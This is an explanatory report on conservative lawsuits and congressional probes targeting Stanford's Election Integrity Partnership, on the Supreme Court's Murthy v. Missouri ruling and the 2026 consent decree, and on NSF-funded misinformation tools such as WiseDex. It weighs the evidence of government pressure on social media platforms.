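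Most of the defendants were based far from Louisiana and argued that a court there had no power over them. In December 2024 the judge, Terry Doughty, refused to dismiss the case and allowed jurisdictional discovery, in which the plaintiffs could demand documents and testimony about the defendants' connections to the state. He did not decide whether the court had jurisdiction or whether the allegations were true. In a press release headed "VICTORY", America First Legal said the court had affirmed that its allegations were substantial, and one of the group's lawyers was confident that the documents would show "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana".

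#### What the plaintiffs found

Hines's case rested on what happened on two days in September 2020. On 8 September the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and social media posts, including a post in which Hines encouraged her followers to lobby their representatives to end the Covid emergency. The next day Facebook removed a different post of hers, which linked to an article called "Masks Don't Work", and began showing her page to fewer people. Her lawyers argued that the EIP must have drawn Facebook's attention to her.

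Discovery produced no messages between the EIP and Facebook about Hines. An EIP analyst had marked her post as out of scope because it was unrelated to the election, and Facebook never took that post down. Facebook gave its own reasons for acting against her page, including repeated sharing of false news, and Hines did not dispute that its Covid rules covered those actions. Facebook was also acting on Covid content before the EIP existed. It labelled about 50 million pieces in April 2020, three months before the EIP began, according to the appeal ruling excerpted in Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026).

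Conservatives can still reasonably dislike what happened. A private citizen had appealed to people to lobby her representatives, and a national political party sent her appeal to a group that reported posts to social media companies. The analyst made the right decision, but the party's list could have reached someone less careful.

Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets from the EIP and the Virality Project concerned The Gateway Pundit, and the researchers had sent some of them to platforms. According to Doughty's opinion, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, companies sometimes replied only that they were reviewing the post or that it broke no rule. In other tickets, the company had "actioned" the post or had already labelled it. DiResta says that in one case Facebook had applied its label hours before the researchers wrote.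 Hoft also complained that Twitter had suspended his account in February 2021, but the EIP's monitoring had ended by then, and its files contained no communication with Twitter about him in the period before the suspension.

The opinion also undermines the Stanford observatory's defence that the EIP never recommended what a platform should do with a post. Doughty wrote that in some tickets the defendants had recommended removing Hoft's posts, and the appeal court also found that EIP participants sometimes recommended actions. Such recommendations were lawful, but Stanford should not have denied making them.

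#### The dismissal and the appeal

On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the whole case. Following *Murthy*, he held that neither Hines nor Hoft had standing, because they could not trace their injuries to the researchers, and because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating. He also found that the researchers had not coerced any platform to censor Hines or Hoft. That finding carries more weight from Doughty than it would from most judges, because in 2023 he had sided with both of them against the federal government, in an injunction that the Supreme Court later overturned.

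The plaintiffs argued that the researchers had acted jointly with officials. Courts recognise that theory, so Techdirt's view that the judge should have thrown the case out at once, because academics are not the government and cannot violate anyone's First Amendment rights, is too simple. But three years later the plaintiffs still had no evidence of joint action.

Doughty first dismissed the case "with prejudice", which would have barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again, then changed this to "without prejudice". Techdirt noted that he gave no explanation and worried that the case might return. He probably made the change because a judge who finds he has no jurisdiction normally cannot issue a final judgment on the merits.

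Hoft accepted the result, but Hines appealed. On 24 November 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges, appointed by Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, ruled for Stanford and Stamos. Her lawyers suggested there might be incriminating messages on Slack or Zoom. The judges replied that she had never challenged Stanford's document production or asked the trial court to order more, although the schedule allowed it. This makes it hard to argue that she lost because discovery was too narrow.

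DiResta (2026) says in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the censorship theory has lost in every court that examined the evidence. The record supports her on the researchers' role, but the courts decided less than this suggests. They held that Hines and Hoft could not connect their own injuries to the defendants. They did not decide whether a flag from the EIP had ever led a platform to remove somebody else's lawful post, and it would be surprising if that had never happened. Still, lawyers who claimed to speak for a class of millions had good reason to choose plaintiffs with strong cases. DiResta thinks they chose Hines for her Louisiana address, which got them a sympathetic judge. That can't fully explain the choice of Hoft, whose website was among the most prominent that the EIP tracked and who also couldn't connect his injuries to the defendants.

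A second case, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, ended the same way. The plaintiffs sued federal officials and the Stanford researchers after platforms restricted their posts about Covid vaccines. In December 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas found no substantive allegation that the Stanford defendants had caused any platform to depart from its own misinformation rules. He thought the plaintiffs had made a plausible case that some Biden administration officials had pressured the companies, but he dismissed those claims too, on other grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman doubts the finding about the officials. The ruling was still subject to review by a more senior judge. In Goldman's account, *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, the plaintiffs got further against officials than against academics, which is what one would expect if the real pressure on platforms came from the government.

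### The closing of the observatory

Stamos left as director of the observatory in November 2023, and DiResta left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. That month, while the lawsuits were still unresolved, Platformer reported that the eight-person observatory was winding down. Another staff member's contract had also run out, and managers had told others to look for jobs elsewhere. The observatory would do no research on the 2024 election or any later one.

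Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" on 14 June. America First Legal later said that the observatory had shut down "amid" its lawsuit and Jordan's investigation, and noted that the EIP had not operated during the 2024 campaign. Stanford strongly disputed that it was dismantling the observatory and said the work would continue under new leadership, including the research on child safety, the journal and the annual conference. Jeff Hancock, the communication professor who had been the observatory's faculty sponsor, took over what remained.

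Both descriptions are partly right. Some valuable work survived, and the observatory had recently published important research on child sexual abuse material on social media and in AI training data. But the part that Jordan had investigated was gone, along with the people best known for it, so it was misleading to say simply that the work would continue.

### Pressure, money and caution

Platformer and DiResta blame political pressure for the observatory's closing. Stanford denied this and said the observatory's founding grants had nearly run out. Dean Jackson, who had earlier led the interview study of election researchers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, puts most of the blame on the university.

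There is strong evidence that outside pressure led Stanford to close the observatory. Conservative groups had sued the observatory or its researchers three times by June 2024, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on the defence, a very large sum for a team of eight. The university kept the child-safety work and dropped the election work, as one would expect if it wanted to avoid controversy. But donors may simply have been more willing to fund child safety. The journal, for example, had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

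However, Stanford remained a defendant in *Hines v. Stamos* for more than two years after the observatory closed. If administrators were thinking about legal costs, they must have been thinking mostly of future lawsuits.

Funding alone is a less convincing explanation. In the days after Platformer's report, researchers and funders told Jackson that private foundations had been more willing to keep paying for this work than many had feared. Public funders were more nervous. In 2023 the National Institutes of Health halted a planned $150 million health communication research programme, and some people suspected political pressure. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, stopped funding the Global Disinformation Index, a group that studies how advertising supports disinformation, even though the grant was for work outside the United States.

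Jackson says the problem was the institutions that would have received the money. Universities avoid risk, and some were declining to raise funds for disinformation research at all. A centre whose grants are ending will close if nobody seeks new ones, so Stanford's explanation could be true without settling why the money ran out. DiResta's experience is consistent with Jackson's account. She is grateful that Stanford paid for her legal defence, but she says it would not publicly correct false claims about her work.

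Jackson wants universities to treat the attacks as a sustained campaign and recognize that concessions will only encourage it. Foundations, advised by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already set up a fund to give researchers free legal help. Most of those who contacted it needed advice about threats, and only a few needed representation in court. Jackson thinks the fund is too small and suggests that a single billionaire could endow a permanent one for academic freedom. He also wants researchers who are not under attack to speak up for those who are.

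His argument has some weaknesses. Little is public about what foundations spend, and funders have an obvious interest in denying that they have been scared off. DiResta also sat on the board of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, although the editors say she had no part in it. Jackson concedes that a university has good reasons to look after its finances and keep out of party politics. An administrator might honestly doubt that a group that reports citizens' posts to companies belongs in a university, however a court would rule on it.

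Institutions responded differently to similar treatment. The University of Washington faced the same accusations and also had to deal with records requests, but Starbird's centre kept studying election rumours in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, survived a lawsuit from Elon Musk's X and may have gained from the publicity. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative outlets, laid off about a dozen people after lawsuits by Musk and Republican state attorneys general. Stanford could have afforded to keep the observatory, but most likely decided not to because political pressure had made it a liability.

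The subpoena and the lawsuit drew on many of the same accusations, and both could burden their targets without anyone having to prove the accusations. This matters for any later campaign that borrowed these methods. Jordan could celebrate the end of the observatory's election work two years before a court ruled on the evidence.

### After Stanford

Jackson expected the campaign to spread. In April 2024 Mike Benz told a Heritage Foundation panel that "media literacy", which means teaching people how to judge news sources, amounted to re-educating people who read the wrong ones. The following month Liber-net, a venture associated with Taibbi and Shellenberger, held a meeting in Catalonia for opponents of online censorship.

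In late 2025 Jordan also wrote to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, the observatory's former home, about a meeting it had held with foreign regulators who enforce online-safety laws. He was concerned that they would use those laws to restrict what Americans could say. That worry is more tangible than the one about the EIP because regulators, unlike research groups, can fine companies. It still doesn't follow that a university should not host a discussion with regulators.

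By 2026 researchers who study influence operations had also lost many of their government contacts. The State Department had closed its Global Engagement Center, the FBI had disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA had severely cut its election-security work. The new administration had cancelled research grants in the field. DiResta blames the censorship theory for these changes, and points out that Trump signed an order on his first day back in office that treated federal censorship as an established fact. Some of the researchers sued in *Hines v. Stamos* had changed jobs or cut back their work.

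The campaign's leaders have continued despite the court rulings. Benz became a special government employee at what was left of USAID, the foreign-aid agency he had accused of running a censorship operation. On 24 November 2026, the day Hines lost her appeal, he began publishing documents from USAID's files. DiResta says the documents show mostly routine contact with platforms, some of it about death threats against the agency's staff.

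## Murthy v. Missouri and the evidence of government pressure

Critics had much better evidence against federal officials than against researchers, and most of it came out because of *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri and Louisiana filed the case on 5 May 2022. Jill Hines and Jim Hoft joined it that August, along with three doctors who had opposed lockdowns or vaccine mandates: Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty. The plaintiffs accused dozens of officials and agencies of pressing social media companies to suppress posts about Covid and the 2020 election, but did not sue the companies. They wanted an injunction, a court order to stop officials from applying such pressure in future.

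### The White House and Facebook

Judge Terry Doughty allowed extensive discovery before he ruled, and it produced the officials' emails. The most damaging came from Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, and Andy Slavitt, its senior adviser on Covid. Justice Samuel Alito quotes them at length in his dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

In March 2021 Flaherty accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" about vaccine misinformation, and Slavitt told the company that the White House had been "considering our options on what to do about it". Facebook promised to limit the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination, although it acknowledged that users' stories of their own experiences were often true. In April a video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine became one of the most viewed vaccine posts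 of the week. Facebook said the video did not qualify for removal, but that the company would show it to fewer people. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", meaning the 6 January attack on the Capitol.

Officials also applied pressure in public. In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, asked platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and added that President Biden supported a robust antitrust programme. On 16 July Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Within days the White House confirmed it was reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the administration, and in August it tightened its Covid rules.

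The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Facebook's internal messages, and its Republican staff published them in a report on 1 May 2024. The messages show that Facebook employees often disagreed with the White House. One executive told Slavitt that taking down a meme about vaccine injuries would seriously intrude on free expression. An employee suspected that officials were blaming Facebook because the vaccination campaign was going badly. But the company decided to look for concessions to make, given the "bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration". It needed the government's help, for example, in a dispute with the European Union over data transfers. According to Alito, that decision led to the August rule changes.

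These messages are the best evidence for the conservative side. Facebook's staff were writing to each other and had no reason to exaggerate the pressure, and they changed rules they had been inclined to defend.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a similar account in a letter to Jim Jordan on 26 August 2024. He wrote that senior Biden officials had pressed the company for months to remove Covid posts, including humour and satire, but that Facebook itself had decided what to remove. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Facebook had not spoken out against it. Zuckerberg had reasons to please Jordan, because Jordan could subpoena him and Donald Trump might win the election ten weeks later. But the internal messages from 2021 support his account of the pressure.

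There is some evidence on the other side. Facebook rejected several of the White House's suggestions. One official wrote that the White House did not think platforms should remove posts expressing vaccine hesitancy, though "slowing it down seems reasonable". Some of the harshest-sounding messages also had innocent explanations. An appeal court quoted a demand to remove an account "immediately" as a sign of coercion, but the account seems to have been impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

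### The injunction and the two tests

On 4 July 2023 Doughty granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on what the plaintiffs are likely to prove at trial. He found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably influenced the platforms so heavily that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's own. In his view, "unrelenting pressure" had probably suppressed millions of lawful posts. His order barred officials at these offices, the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from meeting companies or flagging posts to them to get protected speech taken down.

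The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana. The Fifth Circuit's *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023) accepted much of Doughty's reasoning but narrowed his order. The judges explained that a private company's decision counts as the government's if officials coerced or "significantly encouraged" it.

The judges defined significant encouragement as active, meaningful control over a decision. Officials could exercise that control by entangling themselves in how a company decides or by helping to carry the decision out. In an earlier case, a Louisiana racecourse refused someone a stall for a horse. The refusal counted as the state's because state officials closely supervised such decisions and could override them. In another, doctors moved patients out of nursing homes after filling in forms that New York required. The state was not responsible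 because the doctors had used their own professional judgement.

An official coerces a company by hinting at punishment if it refuses a request. The Fifth Circuit considered the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. In a 1963 case, a Rhode Island commission's conduct counted as coercion because it had sent a distributor lists of objectionable books, mentioned prosecution, and had police visit to check that the books were gone. Senator Elizabeth Warren's urging Amazon to stop promoting a book about Covid did not count as coercion, largely because a single senator could not punish Amazon.

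The judges found that the White House and the Surgeon General's office had probably both coerced and significantly encouraged the platforms. They reached the same conclusion about the FBI, on weaker evidence. They conceded that the FBI's messages were not plainly threatening and did not mention consequences. They relied instead on the FBI's authority and on how the platforms had reacted. But by the court's own account, the platforms took down only about half of what the FBI flagged, which suggests that they felt able to refuse. And if the FBI's authority were enough to make a request coercive, almost any request it made to a company would count as coercion.

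The judges found that the CDC had significantly encouraged the platforms but not coerced them. Platforms had asked the agency which claims were false, and one said it could remove certain claims as soon as the CDC debunked them. The judges released the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from the order.

The Fifth Circuit changed its mind about CISA. Until mid-2022 the agency had forwarded reports of false election posts to platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". In September 2023 the court found no plain evidence that a platform had moderated anything because CISA asked. In October it withdrew that opinion and added CISA to the injunction. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) complains that the judges never explained the reversal, which is fair, though it mistakenly describes the new finding as one of coercion. The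 Blaze's *Federal appeals court further curbs Biden administration's ability to police and censor* quotes the court's new reasoning that CISA had pushed platforms towards stricter election policies and told them whether the posts it forwarded were true. However, CISA's messages typically also stated that it would not reward or punish a company for how it handled the posts.

The Supreme Court clarified the rule on threats a few weeks before it decided *Murthy*. In *NRA v. Vullo*, New York's financial regulator had allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be "less interested" in punishing its violations if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association. The Second Circuit, whose coercion test the Fifth Circuit had borrowed in *Murthy*, treated this as ordinary regulatory bargaining. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the NRA's claim proceed, holding that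 officials may not use state power to suppress a group's speech, even through a third party.

Vullo allegedly offered one company a specific bargain. The White House's messages to Facebook were vaguer and came from several people over many months. Alito thought them subtler than Vullo's conduct but "no less coercive".

### Why the plaintiffs lacked standing

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the injunction in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion is entirely about standing.

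The plaintiffs sought an injunction, which cannot undo past harm, so Barrett required them to show that they were likely to suffer new harm. Only the platforms could restrict the plaintiffs' posts, and the platforms were not defendants. The plaintiffs therefore had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to at least one of the officials. Earlier restrictions mattered only as evidence of that risk. If the plaintiffs had sued for damages, she wrote, the cause of those restrictions would have been "the whole ball game".

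A plaintiff could use an earlier restriction as evidence only if she connected it to the official she wanted the court to restrain. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned more generally that, because officials had pressed the platforms for years and the platforms had censored people, the censorship was probably due at least partly to the pressure. Barrett rejected this because platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun long before the pressure. Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018, and it deleted posts about false Covid cures in January 2020, a year before Biden took office. Barrett wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic, and that the platform had then restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it.

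Most of the plaintiffs failed at this point:

- The states relied on a Louisiana legislator's post about children and vaccines, which Facebook had shown to fewer people. They blamed a rule that Facebook wrote with the CDC's help in November 2021 but never gave the date of the restriction, so it might have come first.
- The doctors had all faced restrictions in 2020, before the relevant officials were in contact with the platforms. Their later complaints mostly concerned Twitter and LinkedIn, but their evidence of pressure concerned Facebook. Nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn.
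- Hoft blamed the FBI for Twitter's action against a post about Hunter Biden. Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent, and the post was by Hoft's brother.

Hines had a stronger case, and Barrett was willing to assume that Hines could trace one or two restrictions to officials. But the pressure had mostly ended by the time Hines sued. The CDC had stopped meeting the platforms in March 2022, and the White House's contacts about Covid had "slowed to a trickle" by August. An injunction might also have had no effect, because Facebook could keep enforcing its rules even if officials had originally pressed for them. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in spring 2023, as the government wound down its response to the pandemic.

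The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear others whom the platforms had silenced. Barrett thought this claim would let almost any user sue over anyone else's posts. The Court had recognised such a right only for listeners with a specific connection to the speaker, such as professors who had invited a foreigner to a conference.

In a footnote, Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". Doughty had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for the White House's censorship requests, but the documents he cited concerned a fake account of Biden's granddaughter and a portal for reporting similar problems. He had attributed some public calls for censorship to the defendants, although they came partly from members of Congress, who were not defendants. Following the plaintiffs' draft, he had also written that Facebook agreed to censor posts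 that broke none of its rules, when Facebook had said that some posts did not qualify for removal but did qualify for milder treatment.

The last correction is accurate, but it would not reassure anyone whose post Facebook had hidden, because the company had promised the White House that it would limit the spread of some vaccine posts that contained no "actionable misinformation".

Documents in the House report also weaken Barrett's evidence that Facebook acted independently. She pointed out that Facebook expanded its Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials contacted it. According to the documents, Facebook decided that February to remove claims that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, after "tense conversations with the new Administration". These seem to be the same changes Barrett cited. An executive later explained that the company had been under pressure from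 the administration "and others". Barrett did not discuss the documents, which the committee released after Doughty had ruled.

### Alito on Jill Hines

Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, concentrated on Hines, Facebook and the White House, because the Court needed only one plaintiff with standing to decide whether officials had broken the law. In 2021 Facebook removed two groups that Hines had formed to discuss vaccines. In January 2022 it restricted her account for 30 days for sharing a picture of a display board that showed data from Pfizer's vaccine trials and had been used at a legislative hearing. That May it restricted her for another 90 days over an article about emergency calls for teenagers with heart inflammation after vaccination.

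Alito linked these restrictions to changes in Facebook's rules. In March 2021, after complaints from the White House, the company promised to remove groups that sensationalised the risks of vaccines. In May it began hiding more posts by people who repeatedly shared misinformation, and the August changes made that penalty easier to incur. All of these rules covered posts like Hines's. Alito argued that she did not have to match each restriction with a message from an official, as long as restrictions like hers were a predictable effect of the pressure.

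He relied on a 2019 case about the census. New York had argued that a citizenship question would discourage some immigrant households from replying, and that the state could lose money and a seat in Congress as a result. The Court let New York sue without working out which households would have failed to reply anyway.

Barrett replied that the evidence in the census case showed how the question itself affected response rates, whereas Facebook had been restricting Hines since autumn 2020. She also objected that Hines had not made several of the connections that Alito made for her. For instance, Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, before the August changes. The White House had earlier suggested that Facebook stop recommending such groups, but Facebook said it had already stopped, and the suggestion did not mention deleting them. Barrett thought judges should not search a record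 of more than 26,000 pages for arguments that the plaintiffs had left out. Alito answered that courts have their own duty to check for standing.

Alito has the stronger argument about what had already happened. Facebook wrote tougher rules under pressure and then penalised Hines for the sort of post they covered, so the pressure probably made some difference to how it treated her. He is less convincing about the future. He argued that the White House's threats "did not come with expiration dates", and pointed out that in June 2022 Flaherty had asked Facebook to keep sending reports because vaccines for young children were coming. But a request for reports is much milder than the messages of 2021, and Alito could not show that an order against officials would change how Facebook treated Hines.

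### What the ruling left open

The Court did not decide whether the White House had coerced Facebook. Barrett expressly took no position on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test, so the "significant encouragement" standard remains disputed. Claims that the Court had cleared the Biden administration or confirmed censorship were therefore wrong.

Conservatives objected that the ruling would protect careful officials. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) argued that the ruling made relief much harder to obtain when officials apply pressure out of public view. Alito feared that officials who read the decision alongside *Vullo* would learn to coerce with more sophistication. They have a point, because pressure on a company's general rules may affect millions of users, none of whom can connect it to the removal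 of a particular post. Someone who sued while the pressure continued would have a better chance of an injunction, but users seldom learn of such pressure until it is over.

### Officials and researchers

Very little of this evidence concerns researchers. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* sued only the government, though two of them later brought *Hines v. Stamos*. Hoft's main evidence about the Election Integrity Partnership was a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts. The spreadsheet showed that the EIP, which Barrett called a private entity, had alerted Twitter to an unidentified Gateway Pundit article, but not that CISA had requested the alert or that Twitter had acted on it.

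Researchers influenced what the White House asked for. In April 2021 Flaherty sent Facebook a brief by outside researchers that recommended harsher penalties for accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation. Officials also pressed Facebook to remove the "disinformation dozen", twelve people, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom the Center for Countering Digital Hate blamed for most anti-vaccine content. People who give officials such material should expect them to use it, and can fairly be criticised for recommending that platforms silence someone. But the researchers, unlike officials, could not threaten Facebook with antitrust cases or changes to Section 230.

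The leaders of the wider campaign treated White House pressure and the universities' work as one subject. The Supreme Court's docket lists briefs from Jordan and 44 other members of Congress, and from Taibbi, Shellenberger and other Twitter Files journalists. Good evidence supported their claim about White House pressure, which probably made their claim about universities more believable than it should have been.

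### The consent decree

The case went back to Doughty, who held that the plaintiffs could continue it without the injunction. In November 2024 he allowed more discovery on whether they had standing. The parties were still arguing about the extent of that discovery when Trump returned to office and issued his order on federal censorship.

The government now largely agreed with the plaintiffs. Bhattacharya withdrew as a plaintiff in 2025 because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one of the defendants. Kulldorff withdrew in March 2026 after taking a post in the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. On 23 March the remaining parties signed a settlement, the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal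 pressure on social media*.

For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment for failing to remove or hide protected speech. It also bars them from directing or vetoing a company's moderation decisions. They may still give companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they do not attach a threat. The decree exempts actions authorised by the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a court order.

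The decree is much narrower than Doughty's original order. It protects only posts by the remaining plaintiffs, including Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in their government roles. It covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, but not TikTok or the AI developers to which House Republicans had by then extended the theory of coercion. It does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced platforms.

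| Office | Doughty's order, July 2023 | Fifth Circuit's finding, October 2023 | Decree, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Barred | Coercion and significant encouragement | Not bound |
| Surgeon General | Barred | Coercion and significant encouragement, with the White House | Bound |
| FBI | Barred | Coercion and significant encouragement | Not bound |
| CDC | Barred | Significant encouragement | Bound |
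| CISA | Barred | Significant encouragement | Bound |
| State Department | Barred | No violation | Not bound |
| National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases | Barred | No violation | Not bound |

Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and was now a senator, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) makes this claim in its headline. The decree quotes Trump's order to that effect, but one clause says the settlement should not be read as an admission or as evidence that any allegation is true. The White House was a willing defendant, and its spokesman told The Daily Signal that the pressure campaign was one of the Biden administration's "most egregious acts of corruption".

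The Louisiana Attorney General's Office stressed that the state can now enforce the decree against the federal government. The state must first give an agency at least 15 business days to investigate and correct a violation. If that fails, the court can declare the offending statement void and order officials to withdraw it, but the decree does not let the court fine anyone or award damages.

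## The National Science Foundation grants and the charge of AI-powered censorship

On 6 February 2024 Jim Jordan opened a hearing on AI and censorship by listing the companies his subcommittee had already investigated: Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and, most recently, Amazon. He then turned to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Jordan said it was giving researchers millions of dollars to build AI tools that could censor people "in real time and at scale". This was the first time the campaign had targeted AI research, though none of the projects was AI safety research. The researchers studied misinformation, and some used AI to find it.

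### Track F

The money came from the Convergence Accelerator, a programme the NSF launched in 2019 to bring different disciplines together on problems of national importance. In 2021 the NSF added Track F, "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities, quotes the call for proposals, in which the NSF asked for tools, techniques and teaching materials to increase citizens' trust in public information about health, climate, news and other subjects. The NSF named hackers and misinformation as threats.

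Critics had reason to dislike that goal. Whether people should trust public information depends on whether it is accurate, and by 2021 officials and platforms had treated some open questions about Covid as settled.

In September 2021 the NSF gave twelve teams $750,000 each to develop their ideas and find partners. In 2022 it awarded six of them another $5 million each, bringing the total to $39 million. House Republicans focused on four teams, which had received $13 million between them. According to The Washington Times (2024), the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Meedan, a non-profit that makes fact-checking software, got $5.75 million each. The University of Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got $750,000 each.

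### WiseDex

Michigan's project had one of the smaller awards but became the critics' main example. It began as a plan to have juries judge whether posts were misleading. Its director, Paul Resnick, accepted that people often disagree about this. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant*, he proposed giving jurors fact-checks and other information about a post and letting them deliberate before they judged it. Platforms would then defer to the verdict. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *CSMR awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* adds that the team wanted judgments that people of any political view would accept as legitimate.

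By July 2022 the team was presenting WiseDex, a tool for moderators. Platforms' misinformation policies tend to describe broad categories, which software cannot easily search for. Resnick and Berinsky wrote in *WiseDex* that this made enforcement uneven, especially in languages other than English. WiseDex was supposed to break a policy down into specific claims. If a platform banned false statements about the dangers of approved vaccines, for example, the team could pick one claim from fact-checks that journalists had published and write a "profile" of it. The profile had to contain keywords that a computer could search for and a description that a person could recognise.

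The platform's software would then flag posts that matched the keywords. A human reviewer would look at each one and could use a browser plug-in to label it as misinformation, as the University of Michigan School of Information explains. After that the platform could attach a warning to the post or take it down.

WiseDex's *Public Executive Summary* compares these profiles to image hashes, the short codes platforms use to recognise copies of known pictures. The team admitted that finding matching claims is harder than finding matching images. Keywords also catch posts that mock or dispute a claim, as they did in the Election Integrity Partnership's count of 22 million tweets. The automation was modest for the best-known example of AI-powered censorship, since the computer searched for words and a person made the decision.

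#### The pitch

Notes from the team's first presentation to the NSF harmed the team most. According to the notes, WiseDex would help policymakers at platforms who wanted to "push responsibility for difficult judgments to someone outside the company", and would do so "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". In its slides, the team also promised platforms good publicity, no need to defend their internal procedures, and a way to "get people off our backs".

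This is bad for the researchers because they used the word "censorship" for what their own product would help platforms do, and they offered companies a way to avoid answering for it. Someone whose post has disappeared wants to know who made the decision and how to appeal, and the team was advertising that the company could attribute the decision to someone else.

The notes mention only someone outside the company making moderation decisions, and the original plan was to use juries. *Biden’s AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a press article that the House Judiciary Committee reposted, described the idea as outsourcing moderation from platforms to "government officials", but the notes don't show that the government would make the decisions.

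A narrower version of the worry has more support. The WiseDex team said in its summary that it welcomed enquiries from government agencies that come across false claims, so an agency could have supplied a claim and every platform using the tool could have searched for it. That would have resembled CISA's practice of forwarding election posts to platforms, but on a far larger scale. Nobody has produced evidence that an agency did this.

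The NSF also declined to fund the next stage of WiseDex. The team's proposal was "sadly, not funded", according to the Center for Social Media Responsibility, and its members went back to finishing their study of juries. Jordan didn't mention this when he quoted the pitch. House staff wrote that the NSF understood the work to be censorship and "forged ahead" with the programme anyway, but the NSF had stopped funding WiseDex.

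### The other three projects

Wisconsin's Course Correct was a dashboard that would show journalists where false claims about elections and vaccines were spreading and who was sharing them, so that they could publish corrections. WisPolitics reported in its article on the first award that the team also planned experiments to test which corrections worked. Wisconsin Watch, a local newsroom, joined after the second award, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Wisconsin Watch joins national project to help fight misinformation, preserve democracy*.

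MIT's Search Lit was a teaching project for groups that the researchers considered especially vulnerable to misinformation.

Meedan's Co-Insights would let members of Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities forward doubtful messages to a tip line and get a fact-check or background information in return, according to Meedan's *Co·Insights wins $5m from the National Science Foundation*. The project also included monitoring on a much larger scale. Meedan told the NSF that it was using AI to scan 750,000 blogs and media articles a day and collecting data from major social media platforms.

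### What the documents establish

*The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, an interim report by the Judiciary Committee's Republican staff dated 5 February 2024 and released the next day, says that governments and technology companies could use the tools to shape public opinion "by restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others". The staff had received only about 300 pages from the NSF, and hours after releasing the report, Jordan subpoenaed the agency for the rest (Washington Examiner, *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research*, 2024).

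The MIT researchers wrote in their proposal that "broad swaths of the public cannot effectively sort truth from fiction online", and they singled out veterans, military families, older adults, and rural and indigenous communities. Jordan summed up the message to older Americans and veterans in "flyover country" as "you're too stupid to know what's true". Another passage was about people who held the Bible and the Constitution sacred and preferred reading primary sources to relying on expert consensus. Jordan said these people were "the problem, according to the National Science Foundation".

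Jordan was entitled to be offended, because going back to the original text is a good habit. But he attributed to the NSF a passage that an applicant had written. The passage also seems to come from interview research, since the article the committee reposted quotes a line about "interviewees" who checked news reports this way because they distrusted journalists and academics.

The proposal was also poor evidence of censorship. MIT's researchers called content moderation "too slow and ineffective" and wanted something "proactive" instead. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, suggested at the hearing that the ideal version would be a keyboard that refused to type the words. But the project was designed to teach people how to search, so "proactive" more likely meant reaching readers before they saw a false claim. Such teaching can be patronising or biased, but it does not remove posts.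 Neither MIT nor Michigan got a second award. Together the two universities, which supplied most of the hearing's memorable quotations, had received $1.5 million of the $39 million.

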